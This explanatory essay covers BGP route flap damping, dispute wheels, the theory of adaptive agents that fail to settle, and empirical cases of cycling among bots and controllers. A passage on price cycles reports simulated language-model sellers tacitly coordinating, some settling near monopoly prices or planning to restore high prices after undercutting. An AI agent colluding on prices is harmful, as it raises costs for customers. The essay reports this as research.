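Gray and colleagues found that at least 9% of the networks they measured used damping, most of them with the outdated defaults. Their method is imperfect, partly because an operator can damp some neighbours and not others. APNIC's *A look at Route Flap Damping in the wild* (2020) notes, for example, that a considerable share of networks suppress only their customers' flapping. On the few networks whose settings Gray and colleagues could confirm, the method produced no false positives and found 87% of those that used damping. The 9% figure still seems to be the best estimate available. When someone on the NANOG list asked for a source in March 2026, Randy Bush (2026), who worked on both the measurement and the revised advice, cited this study.

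The revised thresholds may also be out of date. Mosig, Bush and colleagues point out that the volume of BGP updates grew roughly tenfold after the 2010 measurements, so the same settings could now cut off a larger number of stable networks.

Damping mostly harms people who didn't choose it. An operator that suppresses a route saves its own routers some work, but its customers lose access to the destination and the destination loses visitors. Well-connected destinations are affected most, because their extra connections give other networks more alternatives to try after a failure. Some operators also damped small address blocks more harshly, arguing that fewer machines depended on them, which the owners disputed. An attacker can also fake flapping to get someone else's addresses suppressed.

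### Announcing a route the network doesn't prefer

Damping also violates an assumption behind the stability theorems. In the model of Griffin and colleagues, a node always uses its highest-ranked available route. A router that suppresses that route uses a lower-ranked one and announces it to its neighbours, but the announcement doesn't show that the choice is temporary. In *BGP Safety with Spurious Updates*, Suchara, Fabrikant and Rexford call such messages spurious and show that they can start an oscillation in a network that would otherwise settle.

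Their example is almost a BAD GADGET. Each node's routes appear in order of preference:

| Node | Routes |
|---|---|
| 1 | (1 3 0), (1 0) |
| 2 | (2 1 0), (2 0) |
| 3 | (3 2 1 0), (3 2 0), (3 0) |

Without the route (3 2 1 0), this would be a ring of three nodes with no stable state. That extra route makes the dispute wheel harmless, because node 3 can go through node 2 whichever route node 2 uses. Node 3 therefore never offers its direct route, so node 1 uses its own direct route. The network settles on (1 0), (2 1 0) and (3 2 1 0).

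Now let node 3 damp the routes it gets from node 2:

1. Node 2 switches from (2 0) to (2 1 0). For node 3 this counts as a flap, and the penalty crosses the threshold.
2. Node 3 suppresses node 2's route and announces (3 0).
3. Node 1 switches to (1 3 0), so node 2 loses (2 1 0) and goes direct.
4. The penalty decays, and node 3 returns to the route through node 2.
5. Node 1 loses (1 3 0) and goes direct, so node 2 can switch to (2 1 0) again.

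The example proves that damping can turn a harmless wheel into a cycle, but the default settings would probably not sustain this cycle. It depends on a single path change triggering suppression every time. Node 3 starts using node 2's route again when the penalty falls to 750, and a path change adds 500. The total of 1,250 is well below the suppression threshold of 2,000. The cycle would last only if the threshold were much lower or something else also made node 2's route flap.

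Suchara and colleagues generalise this in the Dynamic Path Vector Protocol (DPVP). For a limited time after a node's best route changes, the node may send its neighbours a withdrawal or any route recently available to it. After that, it must announce its actual best route. The model covers damping, the MRAI and several other sources of these temporary messages, such as large routers whose separate processors are briefly inconsistent.

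The MRAI timer matters less here than damping because it delays accurate messages, and the usual definition of safety already allows for any delay. However, Suchara and colleagues show that the timer can make the four-node network of Cittadini and colleagues oscillate. That network is safe only if nodes read all their neighbours' current routes at once.

Suchara and colleagues prove that networks without a dispute wheel still settle when routers use damping and timers, so the Gao-Rexford conditions still guarantee stability. But settling can take far longer. In their worst case, each network in a chain from customer to provider sends *k* spurious messages after every change, so each change at one network causes 2*k* + 1 changes at the next. A chain of *l* networks, counting the destination, can then need (2*k* + 1)^(*l* − 2) phases to settle. With five links and one spurious message per change,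 that is 81 phases, up from the earlier limit of 12. The theory no longer rules out such delays, but they require extremely unlucky timing at every step.

Networks that contain a wheel lose some of their protection. Suchara and colleagues found an exact test for whether such a network can cycle. The test starts at the destination and builds a group of nodes whose routes are certain. A node joins when it prefers a route through this group to every other route that is still possible. If some nodes can never join, each prefers a route through another node outside the group, and spurious messages can keep them switching forever.

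Of two earlier examples, BAD BACKUP passes when its extra link is working, because node 4 prefers that link to all others and joins immediately. DI-SAFE-GREE fails because, although node 2 never prefers its direct route, damping could make it announce that route to node 3, which is enough to start the dispute.

The test is fast for virtually all policies that operators use in practice. The corresponding problem without spurious messages is PSPACE-complete, so including them in the router model makes the check easier. But like the other checks, it needs everyone's rankings.

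### A damped conflict

Mao and colleagues expected damping to make policy oscillations much less frequent, though they knew of none that had actually been observed. One example of a policy oscillation is the three-node BAD GADGET, where each node prefers to go through the next one in the ring. Suppose only node 3 uses damping, with Cisco's settings, and adds a penalty of 500 whenever node 1's path changes.

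After a few rounds, the penalty crosses 2,000 and node 3 ignores the route through node 1. It uses its direct link, node 2 goes through node 3, and node 1 goes direct. No node now has a reason to change, so the switching stops. But because node 1's route is no longer changing, node 3's penalty decays. When it reaches 750, node 3 takes up the route it prefers and the switching starts again. Node 1's path changes four times over the next two rounds, which raises the penalty to about 2,750, and the routes then stay fixed for another 28 minutes.

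If a round takes a minute, damping reduces the switching from about 30 rounds in half an hour to two, so routers have far fewer updates to process. But node 3 goes without a working route that it prefers, while node 2, whose preferences contribute just as much to the dispute, gets its first choice most of the time. An outside observer sees a route that is briefly unstable twice an hour, which looks more like a faulty cable than a conflict between three companies.

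A longer half-life would lengthen the pause but not cure the oscillation, because the penalty eventually decays at any setting and the ring has no stable state under its operators' rankings. The pause would become permanent only if node 3's operator refused the route through node 1 altogether, which would be a change of policy.

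## Does the danger extend from routing to any group of adaptive agents?

The proof that two stable states allow BGP to cycle relies on little that is specific to routing. Each network chooses from a finite list, reacts to its neighbours' latest choices and acts on its own schedule. Jaggard, Schapira and Wright (2011), in *Distributed Computing with Adaptive Heuristics*, showed that two stable states allow any group of participants that behaves this way to cycle. Jaggard, Lutz and colleagues (2017) published the full version in *Dynamics at the Boundary of Game Theory and Distributed Computing*. Here, "agent" means any such participant, whether a router, trader, logic gate or piece of software.

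### The general theorem

The model has *n* agents, each with a finite list of actions. At each time step, a schedule activates some of the agents, they choose new actions simultaneously, and every agent immediately sees the result. As in the BGP proof, the schedule must be fair, meaning that it never permanently stops activating any agent.

Each agent has a reaction rule that determines its next action from what has happened so far. The theorem puts three conditions on these rules:

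- **Deterministic.** The same past always produces the same action.
- **Bounded recall.** The rule uses only the last *k* steps, for some fixed *k*, and possibly the current step number.
- **Self-independent.** The rule ignores the agent's own past and present actions.

In symbols, an agent *i* that acts at step *t* chooses

*a*ᵢ(*t*) = *g*ᵢ(*a*₋ᵢ(*t* − *k*), …, *a*₋ᵢ(*t* − 1), *t*),

where *a*₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's actions. If all the rules have this form and the group can settle in at least two different states, then some starting point and some fair schedule keep it from ever settling.

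An agent that always plays its best response to the others' current choices meets all three conditions, as long as that best response is always unique. Conversely, any self-independent rule that looks only at the current state is a best response in some game, because one can give the agent a payoff of 1 for the action the rule prescribes and 0 for any other. The stable states of such a game are called pure Nash equilibria, so the theorem covers every game with unique best responses and two or more pure Nash equilibria.

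Jaggard and colleagues apply it to people choosing between two technologies, each of whom picks the first if at least half of their friends use it and otherwise picks the second. The system is stable when everyone uses the first and also when everyone uses the second. Because it has these two stable states, any social network with at least one friendship can cycle forever. The same reasoning covers computer chips without a central clock and routers that divide link capacity among connections. It also strengthens the BGP result, because the earlier proof let networks act on outdated information, while here every agent sees the current state and only the order in which agents act can keep the system from settling.

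The theorem fails if one drops either self-independence or bounded recall. An agent that always repeats its current action violates self-independence. It can stay at any of its available actions, and it never cycles. This exception matters in practice because an agent penalized for switching also considers its current action. The theorem doesn't apply to such agents, although they may still cycle for other reasons.

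An example with two agents that choose between A and B shows what bounded recall rules out. Agent 2 copies agent 1's last action. Agent 1 chooses B if it has ever seen agent 2 change from A to B, and otherwise chooses A. If agent 1 starts at B, agent 2 starts at A, and they always act at the same time, they first swap actions. Agent 1 has then seen agent 2 change from A to B, so it chooses B from then on, and agent 2 follows. Two agents that simply copied each other would keep swapping. Agent 1 only needs to remember whether it has seen the change, but it has to remember this forever, which bounded recall doesn't allow.

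### Why two stable states are enough

The proof is a valency argument, a technique that Fischer, Lynch and Paterson introduced to show that computers can't be certain of reaching agreement if one of them may crash. No agent crashes in this model, and the difficulty comes instead from the simplicity of the agents' rules. If they could follow any procedure, agreement would be easy, because one of them could collect everyone's views and announce a decision.

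We call a situation committed if every fair schedule from it ends in the same stable state. The red and blue points in the BGP proof are examples. As in that proof, the aim is to construct a fair schedule that never reaches a committed situation.

1. The schedule can pause everyone for *k* steps, so that each agent's memory contains nothing except the current state. It is therefore enough to consider agents that look only one step back.
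2. Suppose that two committed situations differ only in one agent's current action. Activate that agent first. It ignores its own action, so it makes the same choice in both, and the two situations become identical. Both must therefore lead to the same stable state.
3. Some starting state is uncommitted. If all of them were committed, one could take a start that leads to the first stable state and turn it into a start that leads to the second, changing one agent's action at a time. By step 2, none of these changes would affect the outcome, which is a contradiction.
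4. From any uncommitted situation, the schedule can give any agent *i* a turn without committing the system. Suppose instead that a turn for *i*, now or later, always commits it. By step 2, activating *i* now leads to the same stable state whether *i* acts alone or with others. If the others move first, the resulting situation differs only in *i*'s action from the one in which *i* had moved with them. A turn for *i* at the next step therefore leads to that same stable state, and so on for as long as *i* waits. Since *i* must act eventually, every schedule ends there, so the system was already committed.
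5. The schedule repeats step 4 for each agent in turn, forever.

A group that had settled for good would be committed, so under this schedule the group never settles.

### Limits on waiting

A fair schedule may keep an agent waiting for any length of time, which is unrealistic for most software. But limiting the wait does not always prevent cycling. In *Stateless Computation*, Dolev, Erdmann and colleagues (2016) proved that a group of *n* agents that has two stable states can cycle even if each agent acts at least once in every *n* − 1 consecutive steps, provided that the agents react only to the others' latest actions. Such a group of up to eleven agents can therefore cycle even if every agent acts at least once in every ten steps.

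No general result can do better, because some groups always settle when *r* is any smaller. The example comes from the 2011 version. Each agent chooses X if all the others have chosen X, and otherwise chooses Y. Here is how five of them can cycle:

| Step | Agents that act | Actions of agents 1 to 5 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | Y X X X X |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | X Y X X X |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | X X Y X X |
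| 3 | 3 and 4 | X X X Y X |
| 4 | 4 and 5 | X X X X Y |
| 5 | 5 and 1 | Y X X X X |

The single Y passes from agent to agent, and each agent acts at least once in any four steps. If a third agent acted in any of these steps, it would see the Y and choose Y too. There would then be two Ys, so every agent that acted would see at least one, and all the agents would end up choosing Y. With only two agents, the rule is to copy the other, and the cycle needs both to act in every step.

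Even a group with a single stable state can fail in a way that testing would miss. Jaggard and colleagues constructed groups of *n* agents that always settle if every agent acts at least once every *r* steps, but can cycle if the limit is one step longer. The value of *r* grows in proportion to 2ⁿ. All but two of the agents step through a very long sequence of combinations, and the cycle continues only if the other two act at one particular point in the sequence and stay idle the rest of the time. Tests that used only shorter delays would show the group settling every time.

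### Checking a group in advance

Checking before deployment whether a group of agents will always settle can require a lot of communication. Jaggard and colleagues proved that when each of *n* agents has two actions and knows only its own rule, the number of bits they must exchange to find out grows, in the worst case, in proportion to 2ⁿ. For 30 agents, 2ⁿ is about a billion.

Their proof adapts the long sequence of combinations. Two agents each have a private list of points at which they would let the sequence continue, and the group can cycle if and only if the two lists share a point. In the worst case, checking whether two lists overlap takes communication proportional to their length, and these lists can be about as long as the sequence.

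The problem is also hard when all the rules are collected in one place. If each rule is written as a compact logic circuit, deciding whether the group always settles is PSPACE-complete, so some safe groups almost certainly have no short proof of safety. Dolev and colleagues showed that both kinds of difficulty remain even if all agents act simultaneously in every step.

Jaggard and colleagues built the PSPACE proof on work by Fabrikant and Papadimitriou (2008), who had proved the corresponding result for BGP. Fabrikant and Papadimitriou treated BGP as a game in which each network's strategy is its choice of route, and they also studied sink equilibria, which are sets of states that agents can't leave by making best responses. A stable state is a sink equilibrium with one member, and the six-state cycle of the three-node BAD GADGET is a sink equilibrium with six. *On incremental deployability*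 (Avramopoulos, 2018) describes BGP as computing a sink equilibrium. This is more accurate than saying that BGP finds stable routes, because every finite game has a sink equilibrium but some have no stable state.

Delayed messages make checking harder still. Engelberg, Fabrikant and colleagues proved in *Best-Response Dynamics Out of Sync* that, with arbitrary delays, whether a group of eleven agents settles is undecidable, so no program can answer correctly for every such group. Messages in transit can pile up without limit, and the group can use them as a computer uses storage, which makes the problem as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops. If agents always see one another's current actions, a small fixed number of them is easy to check, because a computer can list all the states and search for loops.

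These results concern the worst case, and some groups are easy to check. Engelberg and colleagues found a fast test for whether any two agents always settle, even with delays. They also studied larger groups in which each agent has two options and a unique best response. Such a group always settles if and only if repeatedly deleting options that are never a best response to what remains leaves one option per agent. Game theorists call these games dominance-solvable. The routing procedure that fixes paths outward from the origin works in much the same way. Each agent can test its own options and announce the ones it deletes, so the check needs little communication. But few games pass it, and any game with two stable states fails.

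### How likely is a cycle?

As in routing, the schedule that causes a cycle may be very unlikely. A small example shows how much depends on timing.

Suppose that two companies' agents exchange invoices and each chooses one of two file formats. Each copies the format the other used last. They start with different formats, and in each round each agent updates with probability *p*, independently of the other. If both update, they swap formats and still disagree. If neither does, nothing changes. They settle when exactly one updates, which has probability

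*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*).

The average wait is 1 / (2*p*(1 − *p*)) rounds.

| Update probability *p* | Chance of settling per round | Average wait | Chance of still disagreeing after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | endless | 100% |
| 0.99 | 0.0198 | 50.5 rounds | 82% |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 5.6 rounds | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 rounds | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 5.6 rounds | 14% |

At *p* = 1 the cycle is certain to continue forever. With the same preferences and any *p* between 0 and 1, a little randomness is enough to end it eventually with probability 1, though this can take a long time if the agents nearly always act together. The calculation also assumes that the agents update independently. If a shared clock or the same outside event triggers both, they may act together far more often than independent agents with the same *p* would.

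Engelberg and colleagues give the general condition. If agents act at random, with probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, they settle with probability 1 exactly when, from every state, some sequence of moves leads to a stable one. Games that meet this condition are called weakly acyclic. The two invoice agents meet it, but BAD GADGET doesn't, because it has no stable state. Checking the condition is again PSPACE-complete in general.

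Agents can also fail to reach a game's stable states even with random timing. Suppose two agents choose among A, B, C and D. Agent 1 always copies agent 2's last choice. Agent 2 copies C and D, but responds to A with B and to B with A. The game is stable when both choose C or both choose D. But if each starts with A or B, agent 1 keeps switching to match agent 2, agent 2 keeps switching to differ, and neither ever has a reason to try C or D.

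### Taking turns

Many game theory results showing that adaptive agents reach a stable state assume that the agents take turns and see each other's moves immediately. The best known concern potential games. In these games, a single number Φ, calculated from the state of the whole group, falls whenever one agent changes its action to its own benefit. If the group has finitely many states, Φ can't fall forever, so any series of beneficial moves by one agent at a time must end in a stable state. This is called the finite improvement property.

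For example, suppose three agents each send their jobs to one of two servers, and an agent's cost is the number of agents on its server. Let Φ be the sum of 1 + 2 + … + *m* over both servers, where *m* is the number of agents on each server. If all three use the first server, each has a cost of 3, and Φ is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. If one of them moves to the second server, its cost falls by 2, from 3 to 1. Φ also falls by 2, to (1 + 2) + 1 = 4. No agent can now lower its cost by moving, so the group has settled.

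But if all three act at once, they all see an empty second server and move there. Φ is still 6, and on the next step they all move back. The potential function guarantees progress only when agents move one at a time. Copying is also a potential game, and the invoice agents fail in the same way when they always update together.

A potential function still helps when timing is random, because it ensures that a series of moves by one agent at a time leads from any unstable state to a stable one. This makes the game weakly acyclic. If each of the three agents acts with probability *p*, they leave the crowded state for a stable one whenever one or two of them move. This has probability 3*p*(1 − *p*), or 0.75 per round at *p* = 0.5.

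### When agents don't know each other's aims

Separate operators usually keep their aims private. Their agents then adapt by an uncoupled process, in which each agent's adjustments may depend on its own payoffs and on what everyone does, but not on the others' payoffs. Agents are in a Nash equilibrium when none could do better by changing only its own probabilities of choosing each action. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved that no uncoupled process that changes smoothly over time and without randomness reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game, even if every game under consideration has exactly one.

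One of their examples has the same structure as BAD GADGET. Three agents in a ring have two actions each, and each wants to choose a different action from the next agent. The only equilibrium is for all three to choose each action with probability ½. Suppose some uncoupled process always led to this equilibrium.

1. A small change to agent 3's payoffs alone moves the equilibrium to a point where agent 1 chooses its first action with probability 0.51, say, while the other two stay at 0.5. In the changed game, the process must come to rest at that point.
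2. Agent 1's rule doesn't depend on agent 3's payoffs. Agent 1 must therefore also stand still at that point in the original game, so its rule doesn't pull it back from 0.51 to 0.5.
3. The same reasoning applies to the other two agents. If *F*ᵢ is the speed at which agent *i* changes its probability *x*ᵢ, then ∂*F*ᵢ/∂*x*ᵢ = 0 at the equilibrium for all three.
4. These three derivatives form the diagonal of the matrix that determines what happens after a small disturbance. The eigenvalues of that matrix add up to the sum of the diagonal, which is zero. But disturbances of the kind Hart and Mas-Colell consider die out only if all the eigenvalues have negative real parts, and then their sum would be negative.

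The proof assumes nothing about how clever the agents are, so it also applies to agents that calculate further ahead, as long as their behaviour can't depend on the other agents' payoffs. The exceptions are families of games in which an agent's own payoffs reveal enough about the others' payoffs, such as two-player zero-sum games. Uncoupled processes can also find equilibria in two-player potential games and in dominance-solvable games.

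With randomness and a little memory, agents can settle on a stable outcome in games that have a pure Nash equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, gave a rule that uses only the last two rounds. If no agent changed its action between those rounds and an agent's own action is a best response, that agent repeats it. Otherwise it picks an action at random. The group keeps trying combinations until it happens to play an equilibrium twice in a row, and then stays there. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Jaggard and colleagues, because the agents act at random and take their own past actions into account.

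The rule guarantees that the group settles with probability 1, but this might take a very long time. Five agents with three options each have 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations. If only one is stable, agents choosing purely at random have a 1 in 243 chance of reaching it in each round, and they must then choose it again in the next round, with the same odds. On average, this takes more than 50,000 rounds.

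### Learning from regret

Another family of rules copes well with both privacy and irregular timing. An agent's regret is the difference between what it earned and what it could have earned with some simple alternative. If *u*ₜ(*a*) is the payoff that action *a* would have brought in round *t*, and *a*ₜ is the action the agent took, its external regret after *T* rounds is

*R*(*T*) = maxₐ Σ *u*ₜ(*a*) − Σ *u*ₜ(*a*ₜ).

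External regret compares the agent with one that always chose the single action that would have worked best overall. Swap regret uses a more demanding comparison, in which the agent could have replaced every use of one action with another, such as taking a side street every time it took the main road. A no-regret rule makes the average regret per round shrink to zero or below over time, whatever the other agents do.

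If all agents keep their swap regret low, the long-run frequencies of their joint choices approach a correlated equilibrium, where no agent would gain by replacing one action with another wherever it occurs in its play. Agents can reach this equilibrium without knowing each other's payoffs. The usual proofs assume that everyone acts in every round, but Jaggard and colleagues pointed out that the results still hold if each agent acts at least once in every *r* steps. One can treat each idle stretch as a single long round with a payoff up to *r* times as large. Engelberg and colleagues cite work by Lagziel and Lehrer showing that agents can avoid regret even when they learn their payoffs late.

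These guarantees concern how often agents choose each action, so they can hold even if the agents never stop switching. In the three-node BAD GADGET, they can hold while one of the nodes changes its route at every step. Suppose a node gets 2 points when its preferred route through the next node works, 1 point for using its direct link, and 0 for choosing an unavailable route. Suppose also that the ring cycles through its six states forever, spending equal time in each. While node 1 uses the route through node 2, that route works two thirds of the time and earns 4/3 points on average, compared with 1 for going direct. While node 1 goes direct, the route through node 2 would work only one third of the time and earn 2/3 points on average. Node 1 therefore has no swap regret, and by symmetry neither do the others.

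## Have automated agents with separate aims actually cycled?

Automated agents with separate aims have cycled, but the evidence is more limited than the theory. Most cases come from simulations, and many of the programs followed simple rules. Nobody seems to have documented a persistent oscillation among language-model agents run by different companies.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* explains in general terms why such groups may not settle. It treats a group as a dynamical system, a set of variables that change over time according to fixed equations. The variables are the agents' actions and the state of their surroundings, plus the agents' strategies if they learn. Such a system may settle, cycle, or behave chaotically, so that tiny differences at the start lead to very different outcomes. Its behavior may also change abruptly when someone adds an agent or alters a setting. For example,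 a single agent that uses Q-learning, a standard method of learning which actions pay off, finds the best strategy under modest conditions, but several such agents can cycle. Most research on these dynamics has used small abstract games and simple learning programs.

Four mechanisms explain most of the reported cases. Agents may have preferences they can't all satisfy at once, as in BAD GADGET. They may react to old information and overshoot. Many agents may respond to one signal in the same way at the same time. Or each agent may multiply a number another agent has just set.

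| Case | Mechanism | Separate operators | Language models | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's editing bots | Conflicting preferences | Yes | No | Edit records |
| Bidding for advertisements | Conflicting preferences | In the model | No | Theory and simulation |
| Competing sellers | Conflicting preferences | Simulated | Yes | Single simulated runs |
| Two-player games | None of the four | Simulated | Yes | About 19,000 short games |
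| Control of a mobile network | Delayed feedback | Simulated | No | 20 laboratory runs |
| Checking of facts | Delayed feedback | No | Yes | Laboratory tests |
| Buyers in a marketplace | One shared signal | In the scenario | In the scenario | Hypothetical |
| Book prices on Amazon | Multiplying rules | Yes | No | Observed prices |

### Conflicting preferences

DISAGREE has stable states because each network controls only its own route, but two agents that control the same object may have no stable state. If one bot always changes a word to its British spelling and another always changes it back, the page can't settle, whatever the timing.

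*Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova et al., 2017) looked for such disputes in ten years of Wikipedia edits. Volunteers separately run Wikipedia's bots, which do chores such as repairing links. The study counted reverts, meaning edits that undo someone else's change. On the English edition, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the decade, while the average human editor reverted other humans about three times.

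Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, examined the edits behind these counts and found that most were routine maintenance. For example, when an editor renames an article, a bot updates the pages that redirect readers to it. If someone later restores the old name, another bot changes the redirects back, and this counts as one bot reverting another. The bots are not in conflict about what the redirects should do, because both are responding to changes made by human editors. Similarly, a count of BGP updates does not separate conflicts between routing policies from routine responses to changes in the network.

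Rings of conflicting preferences can also form among programs that bid for advertising space. Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues (2024), in *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems*, modelled programs that try to win as much as possible while meeting a target, such as spending at most $2 per sale. A program estimates the value of each advertising slot and multiplies all these values by a single number to get its bids. The highest bidder wins the slot and pays the second-highest bid. If the program is doing better than its target, it raises the multiplier to win more slots, and if it is overspending, it lowers the multiplier. In symbols,

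d*m*ᵢ/d*t* = *U*ᵢ(*m*),

where *m*ᵢ is the multiplier of bidder *i*, and *U*ᵢ(*m*) is the value it wins minus the price it pays, adjusted for its target, when all the bidders use the multipliers *m*.

Paes Leme and colleagues prove that two such bidders always reach a stable state, although there may be several, while three bidders can cycle forever. The bidders in this model react instantly to current information, so their cycle, like that of BAD GADGET, does not depend on delay.

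Paes Leme and colleagues built larger examples by imitating the repressilator, a genetic circuit in which each gene suppresses the next one in a ring. Bidders can suppress each other similarly, because a higher bid makes a rival's slots more expensive and so lowers the rival's multiplier. In a ring of three, a rise in bidder 1's multiplier lowers bidder 2's, which lets bidder 3's rise, which lowers bidder 1's again. In a ring of four, the effect on bidder 1 reinforces the original rise, so the ring can settle into one of two states. Odd and even rings of networks differ in the same way.

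An advertiser might not notice the cycle, because it is hard to detect from performance reports. If the program's multiplier never exceeds some limit *B*, the average gap between the value the advertiser wins and the price it pays over a time *T* is at most *B*/*T*. The program therefore meets its target in the long run, even if its bids never settle. The paper's constructions and simulations don't show how often cycling happens in real auctions.

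### Price cycles among language models

Simulated sellers that use language models have produced recurring price cycles. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) had agents sell identical goods for 300 periods. In each period, the seller with the lowest price got all the customers, and sellers tied for the lowest price shared them. Prices could go up to 0.36, and strong competition would have brought them to about 0.11–0.13.

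In one market, both agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash. The history agent received the full record of prices and posted one price per period, while the summary agent received only a summary of its own results and chose a probability for each possible price. The history agent repeatedly returned to a high price, and the summary agent followed it upwards while staying slightly cheaper. Occasionally, the history agent cut its price to win back customers, then raised it again. The market price averaged 0.26, and the summary agent earned 71% of the profit in the last 100 periods.

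This cycle did not occur when the summary agent could see its rival's prices. After about 45 unsettled periods, both agents moved to the top of the price range. The history agent stayed there for the last 100 periods, while the summary agent matched it two thirds of the time and otherwise undercut it by one step.

Identical agents could cycle too. In a market of three history agents, prices repeatedly fell towards the competitive level and then jumped back. With four agents, early attempts to keep prices high failed, but from period 74 all four kept their prices at the ceiling. When they used reasoning, two history agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, also alternated between restoring a high price and undercutting it.

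Undercutting alone can't explain these cycles. If every seller chose its best response to the others' current prices, prices would fall to the competitive level and stay there, because a seller that raised its price alone would sell nothing. To restart the cycle, a seller has to give up sales now in the hope that the others will raise their prices later. Bichler and colleagues found signs of this in the history agents' written notes, nearly all of which mentioned rivals' behaviour, for example in plans to avoid a price war or to return to a high price after a period of low ones. Such notes aren't a reliable record of what produced a decision, but they fit the prices. If this explanation is right, the cycle depends on looking ahead, which routers don't do.

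This evidence is suggestive but limited, because Bichler and colleagues ran each of these markets only once, and prices can look unstable for a long time before they settle, as they did in the four-agent market. They describe the cycles as patterns in particular runs and don't claim that the agents had reached any kind of equilibrium.

Other language models behaved differently in a similar simulation. In *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), three sellers running on Sonnet 4.5 settled near the monopoly price within 20 rounds and stayed there for the rest of the 300 rounds. Sellers running on GPT-5 had a price war partway through and then partly recovered. Those running on Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model, kept lowering their prices until they were selling below cost.

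### Alternating without a conflict

Language models can also alternate between choices for reasons that have little to do with their opponents. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small language models play simple ten-round games, with both players choosing A or B at the same time in each round. When they couldn't exchange messages, 91.5% of the Qwen 2.5 agents and 83.2% of the Granite 3.3 agents changed their choice in every round. A player choosing at random with fixed probabilities would change at most half the time on average.

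In one of the games, Snowdrift, each player does best by choosing the opposite of the other's choice. Most of the Qwen and Granite pairs alternated between both choosing option A and both choosing option B, much as networks A and B did when they switched at the same time.

But the same models also alternated in a game called Harmony, where A is the better choice whatever the other player does, so an agent playing its best response would choose A every time. Both players alternated throughout in 591 of the 600 Qwen games. Conflicting preferences can't explain this, so the alternation probably comes from the way these models respond to a list of past moves. The cycling in Snowdrift fits the players' incentives but may not be caused by them.

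When each player could send a non-binding, one-sentence message before every round, the average rate of switching across the four models fell from 63.8% to 18.9%. The effect was strong for Qwen and Granite but small for Gemma 2 and Falcon 3, which had switched less to begin with. Lorè and colleagues tested 96 combinations of model, game and description, and switching fell significantly in 71 of them and rose significantly in five.

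All four models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. Ten rounds are also too few to tell a persistent oscillation from a transient one.

### Delayed feedback between two controllers

The closest experiment to a conflict between separate vendors' agents concerns a mobile network. O-RAN is an open design for the radio part of such networks that lets programs from different vendors control the same equipment. In *Taming the Agentic RAN*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) tested two controllers with opposing aims in a cell serving two phones. One phone needed short delays, as in a video call, and the other needed high throughput, as in a download. The cell had 51 resource blocks, its units of transmission capacity. Each phone had a quota of blocks, and a cap limited the total to save energy.

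- **The latency agent** raised the call phone's quota by two blocks when its data took longer than 18 milliseconds to arrive. It raised the download phone's quota when throughput fell below 8 megabits per second. When both phones comfortably met their targets, it moved the quotas back towards normal.
- **The energy agent** lowered the cap by two blocks when the phones used less than 72% of it, and raised the cap by two when they used more than 92%.

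Each agent acted every five seconds and had no information about the other. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang expected a feedback loop in which the latency agent would add capacity to shorten delays, the energy agent would treat the spare capacity as waste and lower the cap, and the delays would grow again.

Both agents followed these fixed rules and used no language model. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang chose simple rules so they could attribute any instability to the interaction between the agents. The network software was real, but it ran on a single server with a simulated radio.

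In the direct arrangement, the agents' changes took effect immediately. In the arbitrated arrangement, each agent sent its proposed change to a program called AURA, which applied three checks:

1. **Capacity.** The quotas must fit under the cap, and the call phone must keep a minimum quota.
2. **Dwell time.** Nobody has changed the same quota or cap in the last eight seconds.
3. **Deadband.** The change is at least one block.

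If proposals conflicted, the arbiter gave priority to those that restored the latency target. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also ran the network with no agents and with the latency agent alone. They ran each arrangement five times. Each run lasted six minutes and included two load cycles, in which the call phone's traffic rose from 15 to 22 megabits per second and fell back.

| Average over five runs | No agents | Latency agent alone | Both, direct | Both, arbitrated |
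|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement of the call phone's quota (blocks) | 0 | 19.0 | 10.4 | 1.4 |
| Movement of the cap (blocks) | 0 | 0 | 8.4 | 0.4 |
| Movement of the cap in the second load cycle (blocks) | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Call phone missed its delay target | 82.8% | 81.7% | 84.5% | 92.9% |
| Download phone missed its throughput target | 0.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% | 0.3% |

The first two rows leave out the first 40 seconds of each run. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang conclude that the two agents together cause an instability that neither causes alone, and that arbitration removes it. Arbitration clearly reduced the movement, but the results don't show that each agent is harmless by itself.

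The paper reports that the download phone's throughput failures fell from 40–55% to 0.3%. The 55% comes from the runs with only the latency agent, so that agent starved the download phone on its own. With the energy agent also running, the failure rate was 40.2%.

The cap never moved while the latency agent ran alone, but that agent cannot change the cap. Running the energy agent alone would have been more informative, but Hashemi Natanzi and Tang did not do this. That agent would probably have lowered the cap straight away. In a separate test on the same system, 13 blocks carried 17 megabits per second. At that rate, the two phones' initial traffic of 30 megabits per second needs about 23 blocks, less than half the initial cap of 48. Leaving out the first 40 seconds removes some of this early decline, perhaps most of it, but without runs of the energy agent alone, it is impossible to tell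 how much of the remaining movement came from the interaction.

There is also little evidence of a lasting cycle. In the second load cycle, the cap moved by 0, 2, 0, 2 and 6 blocks in the five direct runs, where 2 blocks is a single step. The test script changed the load, so these movements may be responses to outside disturbances rather than a persistent oscillation.

### How the arbiter stopped the movement

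The arbiter rejected 548 proposals in its five runs, 537 of them for capacity, 11 for dwell time and none for the deadband. The deadband could not have rejected any, because the agents always moved two blocks at a time. A proposal that failed more than one check may have been counted only under capacity, so the dwell time could have mattered more than its 2% share suggests. But the experiment provides little direct evidence for either timing rule.

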